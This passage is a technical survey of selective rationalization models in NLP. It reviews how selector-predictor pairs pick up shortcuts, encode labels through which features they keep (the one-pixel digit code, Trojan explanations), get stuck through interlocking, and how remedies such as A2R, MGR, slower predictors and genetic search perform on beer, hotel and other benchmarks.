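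Any model that learns only from the statistical relation between inputs and labels can rely on features that merely accompany the reason for a label. *FiLoRA* (2026), which introduces a method for controlling which features a model relies on, provides recent evidence from other kinds of data. It ranks groups of features by their mutual information with the label in MM-IMDb, a collection of film posters and plot summaries, and in CREMA-D and RAVDESS, two sets of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Several of the highest-ranked groups consisted mainly of spurious features. The classes were almost as easy to separate after removing all the core features as after removing all the spurious ones, so high mutual information did not identify the features that mattered for the task.

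But selection does change the consequences. A full-text classifier can use the real reason and the shortcut together, whereas a selector with a tight budget may keep the shortcut and drop the real reason, which the predictor then never receives. The artificial dataset shows how much this can matter. Suppose that after training X₂ starts to match the label only 10% of the time, while X₁ remains as reliable as before:

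- A predictor that receives only X₁ is still right 90% of the time.
- A predictor that receives X₁ and X₂ is right 50% of the time.
- A predictor that receives only X₂ is right 10% of the time.

All three had the same accuracy in training. Selection can therefore make a model much more or much less reliable than a full-text classifier, and the training objective doesn't determine which.

Selection also makes the shortcut easier to find. In the punctuation test, the researchers could count how many rationales contained the planted mark. With an ordinary classifier, finding such reliance takes a separate investigation. *UNMASK* (2026) describes one way to begin. For each suspected cue, the method collects the training texts that contain the cue but lack the label usually associated with it. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label significantly more often on these texts than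 on texts without the cue. Only cues that pass this screening go on to a more demanding test with altered texts. Rationales can supply the suspected cues without a separate search, although someone still has to recognise them. A stray comma looks odd, but a reader could easily mistake a fluent sentence about a beer's taste for a reason for its smell rating.

A more basic defence of RNP is that if the predictor really did use the comma, a rationale that includes the comma is accurate, and the fault lies with the classifier, not the explanation. This argument works well for tools that explain a finished classifier, because the explanation has no influence on what the classifier learned. In RNP, however, the selector chooses the predictor's input throughout training, so a poor selection helps produce the poor classifier that it is then used to explain.

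### Does selection protect against distracting text?

Since a selector can also leave out misleading text, rationale models might be harder to fool than ordinary ones. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by inserting a sentence into each test input. In a positive beer review, for example, they added "The tea looks horrible", which leaves the correct label unchanged. The experiment tests whether a selector can recognise irrelevant text. It doesn't directly test shortcuts in the training data, because the models had never seen these insertions in training.

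They compared a full-text BERT classifier with two selector-predictor pairs trained without gold rationales. One pair, VIB, uses the information-bottleneck penalty of Paranjape and colleagues. The other, SPECTRA, selects words by solving a constrained optimisation problem, without random draws. Inserting random words or unrelated sentences from Wikipedia lowered all the models' scores by only about one or two points. Inserting sentences written to mislead lowered them much more. The table gives scores before and after the misleading sentences were inserted, averaged over insertions at the start and the end of the text. The scores are accuracy, except for SQuAD, where they measure overlap with the correct answer.

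| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, checking claims | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC, questions on a passage | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD, finding an answer in a passage | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

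Chen and colleagues conclude that the rationale models are generally more robust, because their scores fell less on four of the five tasks. The scores after the attack support a weaker conclusion. On SQuAD, the full-text model still scored higher than both rationale models, and on MultiRC all three scored within a point of each other. Both rationale models had a large advantage on beer reviews, but the only other clear advantage was a moderate one for VIB on FEVER. On hotel reviews, both did far worse than the full-text model, and SPECTRA was close to guessing.

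When Chen and colleagues added a sentence such as "My car is dirty" to hotel reviews, VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time if it was "clean" or "dirty", and 50% of the time if it was "old" or "new". In beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from an added sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The hotel selector had probably learned that the words "clean" and "dirty" predict the cleanliness rating whatever they describe. That rule works in training because "dirty" in a hotel review nearly always describes the hotel. This dataset shortcut would not show up in the usual rationale scores, because annotators also tend to mark "dirty" as part of the rationale.

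The position of the misleading sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when it came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Chen and colleagues suggest that the selector had learned a bias towards certain positions from the training data.

Training the selector on human-marked rationales didn't solve the problem. On FEVER, it increased VIB's accuracy drop under attack from 5.2 to 8.8 points. On MultiRC, the selector found more of the human-marked sentences but also chose the inserted sentence 58.7% of the time, up from 35.8%. Adding two random Wikipedia sentences to each training text and penalising the selector for choosing them took less work and was more effective, raising VIB's accuracy on attacked FEVER texts from 82.6% to 87.0%. This teaches the selector to skip off-topic text, so it is unlikely to help with a sentence about a beer's taste, which belongs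 in the review and predicts the smell rating.

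## Can the pair be accurate on cues that the data do not contain?

The comma planted in the film reviews predicted the label regardless of what the selector did. But a selector and predictor can also use words that don't predict the label in the data. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang et al., 2019), which introduced the three-player method, describes a simple code that works this way.

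Suppose the full text of a review always determines its label, and the selector keeps only the first word of each negative review and the last word of each positive one. The predictor can detect which end of the review the remaining word came from by looking at the zeros in place of the dropped words, so it outputs the right label every time, even if the remaining word is "the".

This rationale is as short as possible. If the classes are balanced, it carries the full 1 bit of information about the label, so the MMI criterion ranks it at least as high as any real reason. The first and last words of a review need not predict anything by themselves, because the selector's choice between them, based on the whole review, carries the information. In effect, the selector classifies the review and the predictor decodes the result. Yu, Chang and colleagues call this degeneration. The rationale encodes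 the label through trivial features such as position or punctuation, while the real evidence stays among the dropped words.

The code can pass on only what the selector infers about the label from the full text, so the risk is greatest when the selector is powerful enough to classify well. Hiding the positions of the selected tokens from the predictor would not remove the problem, because the selector could still signal the class by keeping a full stop for one class and a comma for the other.

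### Colour words in beer reviews

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* looked for degeneration in RNP using only the part of each beer review that describes appearance, which usually follows a heading such as "appearance:" or "a:". Training penalised any rationale with more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces.

RNP tended to select colours. One positive review praised a dark beer with a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam left on the glass). RNP kept "dark-brown/black color", while the three-player method kept "huge tan" and "thick lacing". RNP was 76.4% accurate on held-out reviews, compared with 80.4% for the three-player method and 82.3% for a classifier given the full text.

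Yu, Chang and colleagues suspect that the selector uses colour words as a code to pass the rating to the predictor. Most descriptions of appearance start with the colour, so the selector could pick one group of colour words for positive reviews and another for negative ones. But colours may also predict the rating on their own. Reviewers might prefer the look of dark beers, and "washed out yellow", from one of the negative reviews, is a complaint. Colour would then be a dataset shortcut, or even a fair reason for the rating. The paper doesn't report how well colour words predict the rating when no selector chooses them, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

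Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. The selector received a label predicted by a separate full-text classifier before choosing any words, which made signalling easy. On the complete beer reviews, with 10% of the words kept, this change raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, close to the full-text classifier's 87.6%, but lowered the precision of the rationales from 86.1% to 68.4%.

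The researchers also trained an independent classifier on the words that the selector had dropped from the appearance-only reviews. It was 85.8% accurate, close to the 87.0% of the selector and predictor. A classifier trained on randomly dropped words was 83.1% accurate. The selector that received the predicted label had therefore left at least as much evidence outside the rationale as random selection would have, and its predictor was still accurate.

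### One pixel per digit

A code of this kind can be the best solution to the training problem. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) for methods that train a selector and predictor together. Their first lemma concerns an input with D features and a label with K classes. If the input fully determines the label, K is no larger than D, and the penalty grows with every feature kept, then the optimal pair keeps at most one feature per input.

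The proof constructs a code:

1. The selector computes the class from the full input.
2. If the class is number k, the selector keeps feature number k and drops everything else. There are enough features for this because K ≤ D.
3. The predictor ignores the value of the feature and outputs the class that its position stands for, so the prediction loss is as low as it can be.
4. A pair that keeps more features cannot predict any better, and it pays a larger penalty.

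With two classes, the selector can do even better by keeping one word for positive reviews and none for negative ones.

Real labels are rarely so certain, but a further lemma extends the idea to noisy labels by letting different masks stand for different probabilities. In the artificial dataset from *Invariant Rationalization*, one fixed feature carried 0.53 bits about the label, and all three together carried 0.74. If the selector keeps X₁ when X₁ and X₂ are both 1, X₂ when both are 0, and X₃ when they differ, the position of the kept feature alone carries the full 0.74 bits. This code carries more information about the label than the true cause does, even though the selector keeps only one feature per text.

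The lemma doesn't apply directly to models with a target length, but these models can still encode the label in which words they select. A code for "positive" and "negative" needs only two different selections, and there are about 10¹⁹ ways to keep 14 words of a 145-word review. Even if the 14 words must be consecutive, there are 132 possible selections.

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with L2X on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained the pair on 60,000 images of 784 pixels each and tested it on 10,000 others, with the selector limited to one pixel per image. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a classifier given the whole image.

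One pixel cannot normally distinguish ten digits, and a separate predictor trained on randomly masked images classified only 11.4% of images correctly from the same pixels. L2X's selector had evidently classified the digit itself and encoded it in the pixel's position. Memorisation can't explain the result, since the encoding also worked on images outside the training set.

Jethani and colleagues chose the one-pixel limit using a tuning rule that seems sensible. They tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels and took the smallest that kept accuracy within five percentage points of the full-image classifier. A search for the shortest rationale that preserves accuracy will tend to favour a code, because real reasons are usually longer.

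But the lemmas describe the optimum, and training may not reach it. On the same digit images, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. When Liu and colleagues had RNP keep about 10% of the text in the decorrelated beer reviews, its precision was between 69% and 81%, depending on the aspect, compared with the 12% to 19% that random selection would give. A pure code would probably score much closer to chance, so RNP must usually have selected text about the right aspect.

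### Leaving out the feature that decides

A code can also hide one important feature while the rest of the rationale looks sound. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. Troponin, measured in the blood, indicates heart injury. If its level is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative.

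The selector can leave out troponin even though it matters for every patient. It keeps the heart imaging for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the others, so the predictor can infer the troponin result from which of the two it receives. Including troponin would increase the penalty without improving the prediction.

Their second lemma generalises this example. Suppose a decision tree produces the label, and each branch ends in a different set of features. The optimal selector then keeps the features at the end of the relevant branch and omits those that only determine which branch applies.

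They tested this on three artificial datasets with eleven features each. The sign of the eleventh feature decides which of the others determine the label, so the eleventh is relevant to every example. The lemma predicts that it is selected in 0% of examples at the optimum. INVASE selected it in 38–47%. L2X selected it in 24% and 31% on two datasets, where it could keep four features, and in 62% on the third, where it could keep five but only four of the other features determined the label for either sign. The researchers attribute the rates above zero to incomplete optimisation for INVASE and to spare room in the feature budget for L2X.

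Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) showed in *Hide&Seek* that the branches need not end in different sets of features. They studied "switch features", which matter only through the range their value falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. The selector can drop the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means warm weather. This lowers the penalty without changing the predictions.

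They proved that a pair can omit such a feature in at least as large a share of examples as fall in the feature's most common range, and still achieve a lower loss than a pair that selects correctly. If the switch is the sign of a variable that is positive in half of the examples, the pair can omit it in at least half of them. Over 20 runs on artificial datasets like those of Jethani and colleagues, INVASE typically selected the switch in about 51% of examples and L2X in about 58%.

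The results closely match the theory, but the theorem guarantees only that such a solution exists, not that training will find it or stop there. When Ellinson and colleagues made the features slightly correlated, INVASE selected the switch in only 6% of examples in one set of runs.

The rest of INVASE's selections were almost perfect. In the main experiment, it found between 83% and 90% of the relevant features, and it would have found at least 99.8% if it had always included the switch. An error like this would be hard to notice in text, because every selected word could still be a good reason. Suppose reviewers judge a stout by its foam and a pilsner by its clarity. A selector could keep the relevant remark about foam or clarity but always drop the beer's style, which determines which of the two matters.

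### How choosing creates a correlation

Liu and colleagues explain how a pattern T that is independent of the label Y, so that P(Y|T) = P(Y), can become predictive during training. They call such a pattern trivial. The selected rationales Z are samples from P(Y,Z|g), where g is the selector with its current weights. Earlier work had treated them as samples from P(Y,Z), the distribution of labels and rationales in the data. Y and Z can be dependent given g even if they are independent in the data.

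In an invented example, 90 of 100 positive reviews and 90 of 100 negative reviews contain a full stop. The full stop is trivial because half of the reviews that contain one are positive and half are negative. The table shows what happens as the selector becomes more selective, if the only information the predictor gets is whether the rationale contains a full stop.

| Selector's behaviour | Positive reviews with a full stop in the rationale | Negative reviews with a full stop in the rationale | Best possible accuracy | Information about the label |
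|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every full stop | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0 bits |
| Slightly favours positive reviews | 54 | 36 | 59% | 0.02 bits |
| Strongly favours positive reviews | 81 | 9 | 86% | 0.42 bits |
| Keeps full stops in positive reviews only | 90 | 0 | 95% | 0.76 bits |

The reviews are the same in every row. In the last row, a rationale with a full stop always comes from a positive review, and the only errors are the ten positive reviews with no full stop to keep. The second row shows how this can start. A small accidental preference in the selector makes a full stop weak evidence of a positive label. Once the predictor uses that evidence, training rewards the selector for strengthening the preference.

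Liu and colleagues give a real example of this in the beer review with the lone full stop. The review was positive about appearance and described a "murky, semi-opaque honey" colour, but RNP kept only the full stop and still predicted the right label. They describe the example as cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Conditioning on a particular selector g creates a correlation only when the selector's choice depends on the rest of the review. In the first row of the table, the selector keeps every full stop and the correlation stays at zero.

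According to *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024), a selection carries no extra information about the label or the dropped features if and only if the probability of each mask depends solely on the values of the features it keeps. The selector violates this condition if changing a dropped "lovely" to "awful" alters the probability that it keeps only the full stop.

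They illustrate the problem with two independent features, each 0 or 1, whose sum is the label. Nobody can know the sum for certain from one feature. But a selector that has access to both can choose masks as follows:

| Features | What the predictor receives | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | Second feature is 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | Nothing | 0 |

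The selector keeps only three of the eight feature values in the table. Each row still looks different to the predictor, so it can always output the correct sum and even reconstruct the missing values. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had warned that features the predictor never receives can strongly influence its prediction through a hidden code.

The condition also distinguishes cues the selector creates from shortcuts in the dataset. A selector that always kept the first token of each film review would satisfy the condition, because its choice would not depend on the text, but it would still pass the planted comma to the predictor. The selector that keeps full stops only in positive reviews violates the condition, even though the data contain no shortcut.

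However, the condition is too strict a test of whether a rationale is misleading. Even a selector that only looks for the most informative sentence has to compare it with the others, so its choice depends on text that it then drops. Oosterhuis and colleagues found no existing method that meets the condition. A violation shows that the mask can carry extra information, but not how much it carries or whether the predictor uses it.

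### Signalling or memorising?

Liu and colleagues' main experiment on this problem used the decorrelated aroma reviews. They removed prediction accuracy from the selector's objective, so the selector learned only to keep about 10% of the text, in effect at random. They then trained a predictor on these fragments, and its accuracy on the training reviews reached about 95%, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. When they gave the same fragments to the full-text predictor, it was right only about 58% of the time. They concluded that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the new predictor had learned to predict labels from meaningless patterns.

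That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence that the selector created those patterns, because the selector had no incentive to choose differently for each class. Jethani and colleagues note in one of their proofs that a mask drawn independently of the text carries no information about the label.

Chance alone could not make a common pattern very informative either. If a full stop survived in the fragments from 3,000 of the about 30,000 training reviews, the share of positive reviews among those 3,000 would usually be within two percentage points of 50%, which is too small an imbalance to support an accuracy of 95%.

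Memorisation is a better explanation. A fragment of about 14 words is enough to identify most reviews, so the predictor could learn each one's label separately. This would be hard if the selector drew entirely new words each time it processed a review, but the objective still penalised broken-up selections, which probably pushed the selector towards stable spans.

The validation results also suggest memorisation. The predictor trained on fragments did poorly on new reviews, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on trivial patterns. A code shared by the selector and predictor should have worked on new reviews too, as L2X's one-pixel code did on new digits. The predictor may still have used correlations absent from the wider data, but it could have found them in any fixed set of random fragments, without a selector that signals the label.

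The 58% figure may also understate how much sentiment the fragments contained. The full-text predictor was never trained on fragments, so some of its errors may be due to the unfamiliar input. When Yu, Chang and colleagues trained a predictor on a random 10% of the words, it was 65.7% accurate for appearance, and when they used 20%, it was 72.3% accurate. Appearance may be easier to predict than aroma, but these results suggest that random fragments contain some information about sentiment, though far too little for 95% accuracy.

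Liu and colleagues found more direct evidence by attacking RNP, whose selector and predictor had trained together as usual. They trained an extra selector to find words in each beer review that would make RNP's predictor output the wrong label, and it succeeded very often. If the predictor had learned to treat a full stop as positive, for example, the extra selector could pick a full stop from a negative review. A predictor that relied on real reasons should be harder to fool, because a negative review may contain no good reason for a positive label.

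Many beer reviews contain both praise and criticism. An attacker searching for a positive cue in a review with a poor aroma rating could select real praise for the taste, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the predictor relied on a meaningless pattern.

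## Why does further training not correct a bad selection?

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* explains why further training often fails to correct a bad selection, even when other words would allow better predictions. The predictor trains only on the words the selector picks, so it learns to use those and stays bad at using the rest. Switching to better words then raises the loss at first, and training pushes the selector back to its old choice. The paper calls this interlocking.

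### Two stable outcomes

Suppose a review has two sentences and the selector keeps one of them. Sentence 1 is the better evidence for the label. The paper gives illustrative payoffs for this case, shown here as losses, so lower is better:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

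If the selector starts with sentence 2 and the predictor adapts to it, the loss is 2. The loss rises to 10 if only the selector switches to sentence 1, and to 20 if only the predictor does. This is a Nash equilibrium, because changing either model alone doesn't reduce the loss. Using sentence 1 is also an equilibrium, with a loss of 1, but the pair can reach it only if both models change.

Real training changes the selector gradually. Let π be the probability that it keeps sentence 1. The average loss is then 20 − 19π with the predictor fitted to sentence 1, and 2 + 8π with the other predictor. If these are the only two predictors available, the lower of the two losses rises from 2 at π = 0 to 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1 at π = 1. A selector that starts near π = 0 and follows the gradient will move to 0.

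The paper's theorem generalises this. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is linear in the selection probabilities. The best achievable loss, L*, is the minimum over all predictors, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, which means that it can bulge upwards between two points but never sag. For two selectors π₁ and π₂ and any β between 0 and 1:

L*(βπ₁ + (1 − β)π₂) ≥ βL*(π₁) + (1 − β)L*(π₂)

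In other words, one predictor that has to handle a mixture of selections does no better than two predictors that each specialise in one.

The theorem allows bad stable outcomes but doesn't guarantee them. A straight line from 2 down to 1 is concave but has no bump for training to get stuck behind. L* would follow that line if the predictor had enough capacity to learn both sentences separately and the selector chose between them at random. The theorem also leaves out a practical obstacle, because L* assumes that the predictor has fully adapted to the current mixture, while a real predictor takes time to adapt. If the selector keeps sentence 1 in only 1% of reviews, the predictor has few chances to learn from it.

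### Giving RNP a bad start

The researchers tested whether RNP could recover from a bad start on beer reviews, where the first sentence is usually about appearance. For palate, the first sentence contains the gold rationale in only 0.2% of the test reviews. They pretrained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data, then trained it jointly with a new selector. With 20 passes of pretraining, RNP still selected the first sentence of every review for palate after joint training, and its rationale F1 was 0.6, compared with 51.0 after a normal start. With ten passes, F1 was 5.5. The effect was smaller for aroma, where F1 was 61.5 with ten passes and 11.0 with 20.

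A second experiment changed the data instead of the predictor, adding a comma or full stop to the start of each review, as in the earlier test on film reviews. The mark matched the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time, rates deliberately set below the accuracy a predictor could reach using the real reason. At 80%, RNP trained on aroma still selected the first sentence in 99.9% of reviews, and its F1 was 3.4. A model can therefore come to rely on a dataset shortcut even when it is weaker evidence than the real reason, probably because the predictor learns the shortcut sooner.

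### When the better outcome is the shortcut

Fixing interlocking helps the selector and predictor reach a lower loss. But *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* notes that, with sufficiently powerful networks, the lowest possible loss gives the selection that is best under the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, which doesn't distinguish causes from correlates.

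In the artificial dataset with one cause and two shortcuts, for example, the cause X₁ would be a worse choice under this criterion than X₂, an effect of the label, if X₁ were slightly less reliable. A selector and predictor that started with X₁ might stay there because of interlocking, and a perfect remedy for interlocking would move them to the shortcut. Such remedies should therefore help when the real reason is the best available predictor, but can do harm otherwise.

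### A second predictor with soft attention

The paper's remedy, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor, the attention predictor, during training. The selector gives each part of the text a weight, and the weights sum to one. The ordinary predictor receives only the parts with the highest weights, while the attention predictor reads the whole text, with each part counting in proportion to its weight. A part with a low weight still has some influence on the attention predictor's output, so training can raise the weight of a useful part before the selector stops selecting its current ones.

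Training minimises two costs:

- The ordinary predictor minimises its own prediction loss plus λ times the disagreement between the two predictors.
- The selector and the attention predictor minimise the attention predictor's loss plus λ times the same disagreement.

The researchers compute the disagreement as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and they set λ to 1. After training, they discard the attention predictor, so words outside the rationale cannot affect the final prediction.

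Under certain assumptions, the attention predictor's loss is convex in the weights, so it has no separate bad minimum. But with soft attention, the loss is usually lowest when several sentences keep some weight, because the predictor then has more information. The largest weight may even go to the worse sentence. The disagreement term counters this by requiring the selected parts to support the same prediction.

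A2R recovered from most of the bad starts. With the planted mark at 80%, its F1 for aroma was 53.2, compared with 3.4 for RNP. With a normal start, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but made almost no difference for appearance. The researchers had expected this pattern. On aroma and palate, RNP selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven epochs (passes through the training data), but they saw no serious interlocking on appearance.

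However, A2R failed on palate after 20 passes of pretraining, selecting the first sentence in 97% of reviews. The result was almost the same with λ set to 0, which trains the selector with soft attention alone. In theory, soft attention should not interlock, but the researchers suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small to learn from.

The planted-mark test also doesn't show that A2R rejects shortcuts, because the mark was designed to be less predictive of the label than the real reason. If the mark had matched the label 95% of the time, selecting it would have lowered the loss of both predictors, and requiring them to agree would not have prevented its selection.

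### A slower predictor

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, kept RNP's structure and changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. They multiplied the predictor's rate by the share of words selected. If the selector keeps 15% of the text, the predictor's rate is 15% of the selector's. The predictor then has less chance to fit poor early selections before the selector tries others.

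Their theoretical argument uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the predictor's output and the change in its input that caused it. Take one negative and one positive review, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the errors in their predicted probabilities. If d is the distance between the two rationales, then

d ≥ (1 − ε₁ − ε₂) ÷ L

With errors of 0.1 each, the rationales must be at least 0.4 apart if L is 2, but only 0.04 apart if L is 20. A predictor with a small L therefore can't be accurate unless the selector finds rationales that differ clearly between the classes. In hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues found that the average word vectors of gold rationales from positive and negative reviews were further apart than those of randomly chosen words. They also found that L grew sharply when the predictor learned faster than the selector, and stayed much smaller when the predictor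 learned more slowly.

On the decorrelated beer reviews, the change raised RNP's F1 from 73.2 to 84.5 for appearance, from 64.9 to 77.3 for aroma and from 61.5 to 67.4 for palate. The gains were large for a one-line change, and they didn't depend much on the exact rate as long as the predictor learned more slowly than the selector. The formula for the rate is a heuristic, and there is no proof that it is the best choice.

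The distance argument does not protect against dataset shortcuts. The theorem assumes that rationales far enough apart are probably "informative", here meaning that they express a clear sentiment. Praise and criticism of a beer's taste are also far apart, so a predictor with a small L can use them to predict the smell rating.

In one of the method's published errors, the selector chose a passage about a hotel's breakfast and friendly staff as the rationale for a positive cleanliness rating. Liu and colleagues describe this as a failure of logical reasoning, because the model should have inferred cleanliness from the word "comfortable". A simpler explanation is that hotels with good service also tend to be clean. On cleanliness, the method labelled 97.0% of reviews correctly, but its rationale F1 was only 41.8.

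### Several selectors for one predictor

*MGR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains three selectors with one shared predictor. Each selector starts from different random weights and has its own learning rate, so the predictor receives varied rationales early in training and is less likely to adapt to one selector's mistakes. The loss is the average over the three. The selectors gradually converge on nearly the same choices, so only the first is needed after training.

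Unlike the other remedies, MGR comes with a theoretical argument that it also reduces reliance on dataset shortcuts. Suppose *k* of *n* selectors initially pick the real reason and the rest pick a shortcut. Each selector contributes a payoff of *a* if the predictor fits its selection and *b* if it doesn't, where *a* > *b*. Moving the predictor towards the real reason changes the total payoff in proportion to (*a* − *b*)(2*k* − *n*), so the predictor follows the majority. If each selector has a probability *P* above 0.5 of starting with the real reason, adding selectors makes a wrong majority less likely.

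Liu and colleagues estimate P at 0.67 for aroma. The second row below uses an invented value to show what happens when P is lower.

| Probability that a selector starts with the real reason | Wrong majority, 1 selector | Wrong majority, 3 selectors | Wrong majority, 9 selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 33% | 25% | 14% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 65% | 73% |

The conclusion depends entirely on P, and the estimate of 0.67 is doubtful because it is based on counts of reviews, while a random selector picks words. The estimate treats reviews in which the aspects agree as containing both the real reason and a shortcut, and all other reviews as containing only the real reason. But only 15.6% of the words in the annotated reviews are marked as being about aroma. Most of the rest concern other aspects or the beer overall, so a new selector could easily start with a shortcut more often than with the real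 reason.

Another assumption in the argument is that the real reason and the shortcut predict the label equally well. If the shortcut predicted it better, the predictor could improve by relying more on the shortcut, even when most selectors had started with the real reason.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On beer reviews with their natural correlations intact, and with about 10% of the text selected, MGR's F1 was 65.0 for appearance, 62.8 for aroma and 61.1 for palate. RNP scored 23.6, 37.6 and 24.0, but Liu and colleagues copied these scores from another paper, so implementation differences may explain part of the gap. The result would make sense if comments about an aspect predict its rating better than comments about other aspects do. Selecting the real reason for the rating would then be the better optimum, and RNP would have missed it because of poor training.

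The next table compares the three remedies on decorrelated beer reviews. Its last column shows results for the palate aspect after 20 passes of pretraining on first sentences. RNP and A2R selected whole sentences, while the other two methods selected words, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Appearance F1 | Aroma F1 | Palate F1 | Palate F1 after bad start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.8 | 65.9 | 51.0 | 0.6 |
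| A2R | 72.9 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 0.6 |
| Slower predictor | 84.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 61.0 |
| MGR | 83.7 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 64.4 |

The slower predictor achieves about the same as MGR without the extra networks. MGR needs twice as many parameters as RNP during training.

### Genetic search

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, stopped training the two models jointly. Their method, GenSPP, works as follows:

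1. Create a population of selectors with random weights.
2. Freeze each selector and train a new predictor from scratch on its rationales.
3. Score each selector by how well its predictor does and how short and unbroken its rationales are.
4. Combine the weights of high-scoring selectors, add random changes, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new selectors.

Every selector gets a new predictor, so a good selection can't score badly just because the predictor had adapted to a different selection. There can still be a region of higher loss between two selectors, but combining weights lets the search skip it.

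Ruggeri and Signorelli tested GenSPP on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts with human-marked reasons for labelling them hateful or offensive. Its rationale F1 was 42.6, compared with 36.2 for the best rival and 29.4 for MGR. Its classification score was 69.7, below the best rival's 73.9. A run took about 78 minutes, compared with four for the rivals, even though the networks were small and the posts no longer than 30 tokens. They expect parallel computation to reduce the time, but it is unclear from these results whether the search would work with long reviews or large pretrained networks.

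GenSPP searches for the shortest selection from which a new predictor can do nearly as well as one given the full text. A strong dataset shortcut meets this requirement, and a one-word shortcut would be preferred over a longer real reason. Training a new predictor each time doesn't prevent this, because each predictor learns the shortcut from the same data.

The same goal also favours cues that the selector creates. GenSPP kept fewer than one word per post on average, and none in the negative posts. Ruggeri and Signorelli present this as flexibility that rival methods lack, because they must select a fixed share of every text. An empty rationale may be right for a harmless post, which contains no hateful words to mark. But it also gives the predictor the label whatever the post contains, through the two-class code that Jethani and colleagues' proof allows.

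## If the predictor sees only the rationale, how can the rationale be wrong?

An empty rationale that gives away the label still counts as faithful in the usual sense, because the predictor received nothing else. But there are three different questions to ask about whether a rationale is correct:

- Did the predictor use these words? This is faithfulness.
- Do people accept them as the reason for the label? This is plausibility.
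- Do they determine the label in the world, and not only in the dataset or the model?

The answers often differ. In the lukewarm film review, the remark about review sites may well have influenced the predictor, but people reject it as a reason, and other viewers' opinions did not make the film bad. Conversely, people would accept the word "disappointing" as a reason, but a predictor could ignore the word itself and infer the label from its position.

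The selector-predictor design does not guarantee even that the rationale shows exactly what the predictor used. Dropped words never reach the predictor, but it may ignore some of the words it receives, and it also receives the pattern of gaps between them.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, add that researchers often confuse explaining a model with explaining the data. Explaining a model requires words that predict its output, while explaining the data requires words that predict the true label. Neither shows what determines the label in the world, since a word can predict the true label by coincidence.

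### How a faithful highlight can mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that faithfulness is not enough, because people read intentions into explanations. Someone who knows that the selector runs before the predictor will probably take the highlighted words for a summary, assuming that the selector picked out the important evidence before the label was decided and that the predictor then used this evidence to choose the label.

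Training does not prevent the selector from classifying the review itself and then picking words that lead the predictor to the same label. The highlight is still faithful, since the predictor received only those words, but it reveals little about how the model arrived at the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg call one version of this a Trojan explanation, in which the highlight conveys the label in a way that readers wouldn't expect. The label might depend on the highlight's position, the number of commas in it, or the absence of evidence for any other class. To test whether real models leave such traces, they trained a separate network to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. For RNP on IMDB film reviews, the network was right 69.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On news articles in four classes it reached 41.4%, against 25% for guessing, but on reports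 of clinical trials it did no better than chance.

Counts of punctuation marks and capital letters in the highlight, together with its length, predicted RNP's decision for 57.8% of the film reviews, compared with 51.2% when the counts came from the full text.

As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that RNP's predictor used such signals. A mask can also predict the label when the selector picks only real reasons. For example, if satisfied reviewers tend to put their verdict in the last sentence and dissatisfied ones complain throughout, the masks for the two classes will differ.

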